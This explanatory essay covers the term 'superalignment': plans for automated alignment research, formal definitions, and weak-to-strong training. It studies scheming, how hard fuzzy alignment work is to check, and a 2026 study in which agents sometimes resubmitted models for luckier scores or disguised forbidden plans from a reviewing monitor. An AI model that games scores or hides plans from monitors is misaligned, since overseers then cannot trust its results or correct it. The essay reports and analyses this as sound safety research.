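The most serious objection is that people may be unable to tell whether the automated researcher's work is any good. Leike acknowledged this problem, telling 80,000 Hours that a system might write an alignment paper whose flaws its readers miss, and that human scientists had sometimes published fake research for decades before anyone noticed. His main worry was that a misaligned system would nudge people towards techniques that don't work.

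Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. They worry that people might believe the plan had succeeded when it hadn't. They set aside deliberate sabotage. They also set aside the case in which humans and AI together find no solution, because people would then at least know that they had failed.

Their argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks," which are tasks with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down the exact rule, but people do it well. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one is also fuzzy, and people may repeatedly get it wrong without finding out. Such judgments go into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how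 likely it is that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If that system will itself do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to evaluate its work.

They give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next system is safe. Some invented numbers show how much can go wrong when the ten are combined. Start with even odds that the system is scheming, and let each paper cut those odds in half. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to

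$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024},$$

which is a chance of about 0.1%. But if all ten papers rest on the same doubtful assumption, so that together they are worth no more than one, the odds are only 1 to 2, or a chance of about 33%. No individual paper has to contain a mistake for this to happen.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and then the theory of relativity undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because people may only discover that an assessment was too optimistic after they have deployed a misaligned system. AI systems that do alignment research may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't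 think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

One reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it, and Leike told 80,000 Hours that this holds for alignment research too. He also wanted to measure how well people can check. Researchers could train a model to insert bugs into code and count how many a person finds with an AI assistant's help. They could also build two systems from the same base model, one trained to sort buggy code from clean code and the other told to list every bug it can find. If the first flags a program as buggy but the second can't identify a bug, the model has detected something it hasn't explained to its supervisors.

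These tests are useful, but they cover only mistakes that some model can recognize. They would not help if the AI researcher and its human reviewers all overestimated how broadly an experiment's results applied, because none of them would know there was a mistake to report.

In *Alignment is not solved*, published a few months before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, Leike gave a different reply. He accepted that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task but argued that people have already made much of it measurable. For example, weak-to-strong training has a numerical score, and AI auditors can measure how often a model misbehaves. Where the automated researchers have poor judgment about which ideas are promising, they could try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate those many times. Even if people had to keep making the hardest decisions, he wrote, these take up only a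 very small part of their research time, so automating the engineering would still let them do far more.

Replication does little about blind spots that copies of a model share, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. The reader also thought that nobody could isolate the fuzzy judgments and check them, because they run through all of the work, down to what to plot and which patterns to flag. Leike's reply is strongest where people already have a good measure of success, and a study from August 2026 shows how far AI can get under those conditions.

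### The automated researchers of August 2026

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they had to fix were small open ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

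Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it, which it could not change after seeing the results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying the behavior of a stronger model. The agents could see one another's code and scores.

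For each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{\mathrm{optimum}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others. The evaluators also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

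Leike had told 80,000 Hours that developers must not train a system on the tests they use to check its alignment. Chen and colleagues followed this principle by keeping one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. But when the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. This could be a problem for new kinds of failure, which may have only one test or none.

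Chen and colleagues also asked 28 alignment researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human idea. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

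The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. The study is good evidence that AI can find effective fixes cheaply when it can try many of them, but much weaker evidence that it has better ideas than people. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction.

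A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The study reports no methods from these 39 attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself.

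Another experiment comes close to Leike's argument because a slightly weaker model worked on aligning a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. On an index of general capability from the research institute Epoch AI, the two models score 156 and 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early model to an alignment score of 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

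So a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly more capable one. But people chose the ten failures and the training method, and Sonnet 5 could only supply data. The early model had already received some alignment training, and the 65% comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. The experiment covers a single step of two points on the index, while Leike's argument depends on many steps, including some to systems that people can no longer evaluate.

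The study also doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper it cites. Chen and colleagues picked these tasks partly because fixed tests could show whether a fix worked, without open-ended human judgment. They also expect progress to slow when failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, since researchers can't run hundreds of such experiments in a weekend. If capabilities keep improving quickly in the meantime, each new system will be further ahead of what its predecessor can align.

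The tests can fail too. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. These should help catch the same problem next time, but an automated researcher working from the earlier tests would have had no reason to fix it.

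### How the labs describe the problem now

Leike still uses the word. In a section of *Alignment is not solved* headed "But what about superalignment?", he calls the alignment of superintelligence "an unsolved problem." The post is otherwise optimistic. Automated audits showed Anthropic's models becoming much better aligned over six months of 2025, and he reports that fairly simple additions to their training reduced one group of failures in AI agents to essentially zero. But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode," because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team also spent much of 2025 working on tasks that are hard to judge, but it made little progress and did not really understand why.

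Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in late 2025. He thought current models were quite well aligned but that the problem would probably become substantially harder. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike's warning: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." It also cites safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

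Other researchers work on the same problem under different names. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the alignment of smarter-than-human models "scalable oversight," a term that usually refers to one set of methods rather than the whole problem. Bowkis and colleagues write about aligning artificial superintelligence, and Chen and colleagues write about automating alignment research. Anyone who searched only for "superalignment" would miss much of the current work.

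## Attempts to define superalignment formally

Some academic researchers have kept the word and tried to define it exactly. Huang and colleagues define superalignment as a learning problem. HyunJin Kim and colleagues define it as closing a gap in their March 2025 position paper, *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*. In *A Moral Imperative* (2024), Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues argue that the work can never be finished because human values keep changing.

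An example will help to compare these definitions. A drug company has a model that writes protocols for clinical trials, which set out who may enroll, what dose they take and when the doctors must stop. The model relies on predictions about thousands of interacting proteins, and no expert can tell a sound protocol from a dangerous one. The company still has to train the model on something, so it asks its experts to rate the protocols.

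### A learning problem with unreliable labels

In a December 2024 footnote, Huang and colleagues credited OpenAI with introducing the term and said they would define it exactly. They define superalignment as designing effective and efficient alignment algorithms that learn from "noisy-labeled" data in a scalable way. The definition applies when the task has become too complex for human experts to label and the model is stronger than those experts.

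"Noisy" means that some of the labels are wrong. The standard training formulas ignore this possibility. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, teaches a model to copy good answers. For a query *x* and an example answer *y* made up of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{data}}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the *i*-th token, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data, $P_{data}$. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the example, so the formula treats every token the expert wrote as correct.

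Experts can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to the usual RLHF procedure, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model with a fixed earlier version of itself, $P_{\text{ref}}$. For an answer *y*, the ratio

$$\rho(y)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is above 1 if the model is more likely to give that answer than the earlier version was. If $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, DPO minimizes

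$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

where β is a constant that scales the comparison and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the winner, relative to the earlier version, by more than it raises the loser's. If the expert picked the wrong protocol, the same formula teaches the model to write more like the wrong one.

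As with the million-line program, random mistakes do less damage than shared ones. Suppose the experts choose the better protocol in only 600 of 1,000 pairs. A good algorithm can still find the pattern if the 400 mistakes are random, but probably not if they all involve one hidden flaw that the experts mistake for a strength. Huang and colleagues' word "noisy" covers both cases. They note that researchers have studied noisy labels extensively, but that the problem is harder with language models because an error may affect one token, a passage or the whole answer.

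Huang and colleagues propose a system with three parts. An "attacker" writes queries that the "learner" is likely to get wrong, and a "critic" explains what is good or bad about the learner's answers. The learner improves from these comments and from occasional human ones. Huang and colleagues think this could work in specific areas such as mathematics and coding. Computers can often check answers in those areas, whereas a drug trial may take years to reveal a mistake. The three parts can be versions of one model, in which case the critic may miss the same flaws as the learner. Bowkis and colleagues raised this problem about copies of a model that approve each other's work.

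Huang and colleagues define superalignment as a research activity. By their definition, a team that designs an algorithm to learn from the drug experts' ratings is doing superalignment, but the definition provides no test of whether the resulting model is superaligned. It also doesn't mention human values, which their introduction names as the purpose of superalignment.

### The gap between what a model knows and what it does

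Kim and colleagues try to describe such a model by dividing alignment into task competence, which means carrying out instructions, and value conformity, "doing what it ought to do." For the drug model, competence means writing a protocol that will show whether the drug works, and conformity includes not exposing patients to needless danger. They cover both with a single "golden" utility function, *U*, which gives every output its true score. Nobody has this function, but it lets them state their definition formally.

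They also distinguish a model's capacity from its capability. The capacity of a model $\mathcal{A}$, written $C(\mathcal{A})$, is the information, knowledge and skills it has absorbed, which come mostly from its initial training on large amounts of data. Its capability is the average score of what it actually does across tasks *x*:

$$U(\mathcal{A})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[U(\mathcal{A}(x))\big]$$

A model can have high capacity but low capability. Kim and colleagues point out that language models easily recognize harmful content but often fail to behave safely themselves. They compare this to the gap psychologists find between people's intentions and their behavior.

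Their definition of ordinary alignment uses only capability. A model is aligned with a human $\mathcal{H}$ when

$$|U(\mathcal{A})-U(\mathcal{H})|<\epsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. This can't work for a superhuman model. If the drug model wrote far better protocols than any expert, the difference would be large and the model would count as misaligned because it was too good.

For superalignment, they therefore compare the model with its own capacity. They start with a model whose capacity is much greater than that of the most knowledgeable human, or $C(\mathcal{A})\gg\sup_{\mathcal{H}}C(\mathcal{H})$. Superalignment is then the process of finding

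$$\mathcal{A}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{A}}\big|\,\mathbb{D}_U-\mathbb{D}_C\,\big|$$

without altering $C(\mathcal{A})$. Here $\mathbb{D}_U$ measures how far the model's capability, $U(\mathcal{A})$, is from the human's, $U(\mathcal{H})$, and $\mathbb{D}_C$ does the same for capacity. The best version of the model, $\mathcal{A}^{*}$, is the one for which these two distances are closest.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Take both distances to be simple differences, and let the best expert score 50 for capacity and 50 for capability. The drug model has a capacity of 90, but its protocols are worth only 60. The gap is

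$$|(60-50)-(90-50)|=|10-40|=30.$$

Training that brought the protocols up to 90 would close it.

However, the single score can hide a serious problem. Suppose that *U* simply adds competence to conformity, and that the expert's 50 consists of 25 points for each. One model might reach 90 with 45 points for each, and another with 85 for competence and 5 for conformity. Both would have closed the gap, although the second is much more reckless with patients than the expert. Kim and colleagues don't specify how *U* weighs the two. They could reasonably reply that a true utility function would never simply add them and would heavily penalize a reckless protocol, but the definition still leaves the most important decision to whoever supplies the function.

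The single score also makes a misaligned superintelligence hard to describe. Kim and colleagues define ASI as a system for which $U(\mathcal{A}(x))\gg U(\mathcal{H}(x))$ on every task. Since *U* includes conformity, such a system would seem to already behave far better than people. When they warn that a powerful AI might suddenly pursue its own goals, they have to split the score again, into competence far above the human level and conformity that differs from that of humans. They also mention a superintelligence that is aligned with ethics but not with safety, which a single score can't represent either.

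Kim and colleagues' case that superalignment is achievable rests on two premises. The first is that developers can reach superhuman capacity by training larger models on more data. The second is that once a model's capacity and capability are high enough, people can close a moderate gap between them without golden signals, meaning examples known to be correct. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the second premise, because superalignment is hard due to the lack of reliable signals. Kim and colleagues argue that current methods don't meet these conditions, so the second premise is still mostly a hope.

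They propose to get there by training models of increasing capacity on increasingly difficult tasks, from basic arithmetic through calculus to the unsolved Riemann Hypothesis. Researchers would first train the next model to be more competent, then watch it in a controlled environment, find situations where it does harm, work out safe behavior with the help of earlier models, and train it on that behavior. After each round they would decide how large the next step should be, since the new model may just imitate its weaker teacher's mistakes if the step is too large, and the hard task may stay out of reach if it is too small.

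The position paper has two versions. The earlier title referred to "Parallel Optimization of Competence and Conformity," and the later one replaced "Parallel" with "Alternating," which better describes the procedure because it already alternated between the two goals in the earlier version. The later version also responds to more objections, including the claim that superalignment is only ordinary alignment with more advanced models. Kim and colleagues answer that ordinary alignment assumes people can supply or check the training signal. Both versions acknowledge that the largest model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters.

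### Values that change after training

Kim and colleagues' formula does not depend on time. A year earlier, in March 2024, Puthumanaillam and colleagues had argued that superalignment has to account for time. They describe it in words, as the effort to align systems that outperform human intelligence in all domains with human values and intentions. They object that current language models stop training while values keep changing, so the systems need "continual superalignment." In Kim and colleagues' notation, *U* would become $U_t$, a score according to the values of time *t*. A model that closed its gap in 2024 could then have a large gap in 2026 even if the model had not changed.

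Since people disagree about which values are good, Puthumanaillam and colleagues used the law as an approximation of good values. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose training data ended in early 2023. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that colleges may not consider race in admissions. When the researchers asked Gemini to choose a side, its answer supported considering race as one factor among many and cited a nonexistent 2020 Supreme Court decision, Trump v. Texas. After they told it about the new ruling, its answer supported race-neutral policies instead.

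They also asked Gemini to predict the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2024. It answered $330–$350, but the real price was around $875. After they mentioned a headline about Meta spending billions of dollars on Nvidia's chips, it raised its estimate only to $350–$370.

These experiments show that a model's knowledge goes out of date. This is a different problem from values going out of date, and it isn't enough to make a model misaligned. A court can change the law without public opinion changing, and the case Gemini made up was a factual error. The Nvidia forecast doesn't involve values, since many people with good values also failed to predict the price.

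The argument is stronger than the experiments. A system that a society relied on for decades would need some way to keep up with moral change. If engineers in 1850 had built one and fixed its values permanently, it might still be advising governments not to let women vote. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ask only the AI to adapt, whereas Zeng and colleagues want humans and AI to adapt to each other.

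The suggested remedies include continual training on new data, access to live information and human reviewers who correct the model's outputs. Human review makes sense for a chatbot, but using it on a system that people can no longer supervise assumes that the reviewers would know what to correct.

### Where the verdicts differ

The drug model fits some of the three definitions more clearly than others. It fits Huang and colleagues' definition because it is stronger than the experts at a task they can't label reliably. Kim and colleagues define ASI as superhuman at everything, but they write in a footnote that they do not distinguish it from systems that are superhuman in a single domain, so the drug model probably qualifies. Puthumanaillam and colleagues require superiority in all domains, which would exclude the drug model, but they applied their ideas to Gemini anyway, so the table applies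 them to the drug model too.

| What happens | Huang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Puthumanaillam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the drug can damage some patients' kidneys but omits the warning, because its raters never rewarded it for one | A superalignment problem, because the ratings are unreliable | Not superaligned, because the model does worse than its knowledge allows | Misaligned, because the omission violates current values |
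| Neither the model nor anyone else knows about the kidney damage | Still a superalignment problem, for the same reason | Possibly superaligned, if the model makes full use of what it knows | Possibly aligned, if the protocol meets current standards |
| Regulators tighten the rules on patients' consent after training | No verdict on the change itself | Depends on whether *U* includes the new rule | Misaligned until the model adapts |

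As the unknown kidney damage shows, a model that is superaligned in Kim and colleagues' sense can honestly do its best and still hurt people because it doesn't know enough. This isn't necessarily a fault in the definition, since most people would blame such an accident on a lack of knowledge rather than bad alignment. But if a company advertised a "superaligned" drug model, patients would probably expect more safety than the definition guarantees.

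The omitted warning is a problem under all three definitions, but they imply different repairs. Huang and colleagues would look for an algorithm that handles bad ratings better. Kim and colleagues would try to draw out information the model already has. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' main remedy, updating the model with recent information, might not help at all, because the model already has the information it needs and doesn't use it.

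### The claim to be first

Kim and colleagues say they provide "the first formal definition of superalignment." Huang and colleagues had published theirs about three months earlier. They wrote that they would "formally introduce" the concept, but in their conclusion they called the result "an informal definition." The second description is more accurate, because their numbered equations cover existing methods (initial training, fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO), while they define superalignment itself in a sentence of prose. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also defined the word in prose.

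So if "formal" means that the definition is a formula, Kim and colleagues' claim is consistent with these two papers. Readers of the position paper can't easily check this, because its reference list includes neither. The list also omits Kim and colleagues' own earlier survey of superalignment, published in December 2024.

Kim and colleagues' formula is no more exact than Huang and colleagues' sentence, though. Kim and colleagues require $\mathbb{D}_U$ and $\mathbb{D}_C$ to be "comparable measures" but don't specify them, so two laboratories could choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. With Huang and colleagues' sentence, the laboratories could at least test whether the experts' labels are unreliable and whether the model outperforms the experts on problems with known answers.

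Kim and colleagues think an advantage of their approach is that capacity is potentially measurable. This is true for knowledge people already have, since a tester could ask the drug model about 500 known drug interactions and count the correct answers. But the definition is meant for models that know far more than any human, and a tester would have no answer key for interactions people haven't discovered.

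### What the formulas leave open

The formal work helps clarify what is missing. Huang et al. and Kim et al. both trace the problem to the lack of a reliable training signal, meaning a set of tasks matched with good answers or good judgments. If the drug company had such a set, it could use existing training methods. The two groups disagree about whether to learn from the flawed signal or find a substitute for it.

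Kim and colleagues tested one possible substitute, debate. They gave models questions about long texts and graduate-level science. One model argued for the right answer, another argued for a wrong one, and a third judged. The judge was right 62.19% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo played all three parts, and 74.37% when the stronger GPT-4o replaced it as both the honest debater and the judge. Kim and colleagues concluded that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. But the stronger judge did slightly worse when the stronger debater was the dishonest one, which is the situation that matters most for safety. When GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer against GPT-4 Turbo, a GPT-4o judge was right 57.35% of the time, compared with 60.31% for a GPT-4 Turbo judge. All the judges were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human judges.

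Even a perfect signal would have to reflect somebody's values. Doctors disagree about whether a trial may give some patients a placebo when a proven treatment exists. One group might accept this because it produces clearer results, while another considers it unethical, but *U* has to give the protocol one score. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that competence and conformity are "universally beneficial." Huang and colleagues leave differences between cultures and countries to future research. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use the law, which gives a definite answer, but that answer may differ between the countries where the company runs its trial.

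It is also unclear how anyone would verify success. Kim and colleagues suggest three approximations, but concede in the later version of their paper that a complete method of evaluation "remains an open challenge." One approximation is to test a model in simplified settings, which for the drug model might mean simulated patients. Another is to track how a series of models does on increasingly difficult tasks and extrapolate. Both methods depend on the real trial resembling the easier cases.

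The third suggestion is peer review, where *J* experts each score an output *y* and researchers take the average:

$$\hat U(y)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat U_{\mathcal{H}_j}(y)$$

The hats mark estimates of the true score. Averaging the experts' ratings does not remove the mistakes they all share. Kim and colleagues expect human estimates to be far from the true score once a model is more capable than its reviewers, which is when the company would need the average most.

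## Superalignment as weak-to-strong training

The method sense of "superalignment" comes from an experiment that can be run on existing language models, while the formal definitions describe a model that nobody has built. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues, from OpenAI's Superalignment team, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how far the strong models outperformed the weak ones. They presented this as an analogy for humans supervising a superintelligence. Within two years, some researchers were using "superalignment" to mean the training itself.

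### The experiment of 2023

Suppose the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on questions with true labels, meaning labels known to be right. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels a new set of questions. Some of its labels are wrong.
3. The researchers train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
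4. They train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do this task.

They then test all three models on fresh questions and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student score}-\text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score}-\text{weak score}}$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 81% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is

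$$\frac{81-60}{90-60}=\frac{21}{30}=0.7.$$

The student has closed 70% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from true labels. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues expected that a student could beat the teacher whose labels it learned from, even though the training rewards it for agreeing with every label, right or wrong. They expected this because a large model has already learned a lot before this training begins. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels only have to indicate which parts of its existing knowledge people want it to use. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) accordingly uses "weak" and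 "strong" for a model's latent potential, which is close to what Kim and colleagues call capacity.

### What the strong models learned

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They gave the models three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language tests on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using the data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward model.

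| Task | PGR with plain weak-to-strong training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training through intermediate models |
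| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the weakest results came from reward modeling, the task closest to how companies align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tests, but on chess, larger students with the same teacher recovered less, so the results show no single trend that could be extrapolated to a superintelligence.

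The confidence loss gave the most striking improvement. Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it disagrees with the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's prediction for question *x*, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far apart two predictions are, and α is the weight given to the student's own prediction. If the weak label is "incorrect" but the student gives a 90% probability that the answer is correct, the first term pulls the student's prediction towards "incorrect" and the second towards "correct." Students trained this way copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but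 small students did slightly worse than with plain training.

For chess, Burns and colleagues had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught an even larger one. This is a small-scale version of Leike's plan for each generation of AI to align the next. The method helped considerably on chess, but in early tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

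### Differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a superhuman model trained on human ratings might learn to imitate the answer a human would give. The strong models of 2023 had no comparable practice at predicting small models. The larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did.

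To see how much this mattered, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the weak model's opinion to every question. The student could then match the weak model's labels by copying that sentence. The labels were as accurate as before, but the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

They also compared sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. When the mistakes were random, students often learned to ignore them. When the mistakes followed an easy pattern, such as always mislabeling the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly. Human reviewers who all trust well-written explanations would make mistakes that follow an easy pattern.

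More labels would not necessarily help. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect imitator and a PGR of zero. Later theory supports the concern. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) finds that the student's performance approaches its teacher's unless something constrains the training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes several results that resemble the Pythagorean theorem. In simplified form, they guarantee that

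$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's. A perfect imitator has no misfit, so the formula guarantees it no improvement. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about what the student can learn, and a student can't improve just by disagreeing more.

The second difference is that a superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text. GPT-4 had probably read simple science questions and their answers during pretraining, so weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had written down. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. The students recovered about half of the gap. This shows that the effect doesn't require a model to have seen labeled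 examples before, but the students were still learning categories that people know.

Their plan also assumes that freshly pretrained models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals of their own, and so no reason to deceive their trainers. The experiments could not test this because they measured only the students' performance on the tasks, not the reasons for their answers.

Even the basic effect can fail when weak models label data that differs from what they were trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), plain training on such labels often left the student worse than its teachers. People supervising a superintelligence would be in a similar position, since they would have to judge work unlike anything they had judged before. Jeon and colleagues propose using several weak models and letting the student learn how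 much weight to give each one. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, which helps only if the teachers don't share the same mistakes.

### From analogy to synonym

Burns and colleagues were careful to distinguish their experiment from superalignment itself. They described a general "weak-to-strong learning problem," in which a weak supervisor oversees a much smarter model. Humans supervising a superintelligence would be one case, and a small model supervising GPT-4 is another. When OpenAI published the paper, they presented the work as "a new research direction for superalignment," so weak-to-strong training was one possible way to reach that goal.

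Many later papers distinguish superalignment from weak-to-strong training. *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training setup "as an analogy for super-alignment." Lang, Huang and Li (2025) also call their setup an analogy in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had strong models debate each question, used the arguments to help train a weak model, and then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels. *Beyond the Black Box* uses superalignment for the problem and introduces weak-to-strong training as OpenAI's response to it.

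Researchers had already begun to blur the distinction by February 2024, when Guo and colleagues followed "Vision Superalignment" with "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" in their title. In their abstract, they describe superalignment as evaluating and optimizing the near-superhuman abilities of large models, without mentioning what people intend. That June, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treated weak supervision of strong models as "a general case" of superalignment. This is close to what Burns and colleagues had written, but it makes it easy to present any success with weak labels as progress on superalignment.

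A year later, *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* defined superalignment as aligning superhuman AI "using human oversight or weaker AI models," which made the method part of the definition. Two months after that, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) called weak-to-strong generalization an analogy for superalignment, but then discussed techniques for "superalignment/weak to strong generalization," as if the two terms meant the same thing.

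Lang, Huang and Li's use of "superalignment" changed in a similar way between their papers. Their next paper, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), concludes in its abstract that its method "can help superalignment," but in its introduction calls the method itself a "novel superalignment framework." The method trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and for those it uses the model's own answers instead of weak labels.

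The clearest example of the method sense is *Robust SuperAlignment* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which studies models that handle both images and text. An attacker can often fool such a model by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary weak-to-strong training passes on accuracy with normal images but typically not resistance to these attacks, and they developed a version that passes on both. They write that superalignment "employs" the weak-to-strong approach, and that altered images are normally missing from "the superalignment stage."

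In that last phrase, superalignment has to mean a stage of training, because images can't be missing from an unsolved problem. The finding shows why the name matters. A student can learn to classify normal images from a weak teacher and still be easy to attack, so a model that has been through "the superalignment stage" may not even recognize pictures reliably. *Generalizing Trust*, by Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, describes it as an open question whether robustness, fairness and privacy carry over from weak teachers as accuracy does.

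The word's meaning probably shifted for ordinary reasons. The first weak-to-strong paper came from a team called Superalignment, and it gave researchers code, benchmarks and a score to improve. A researcher can raise a PGR in a few weeks, but nobody can yet test a method on a superintelligence. Naming a new technique after the problem that motivated it is also natural.

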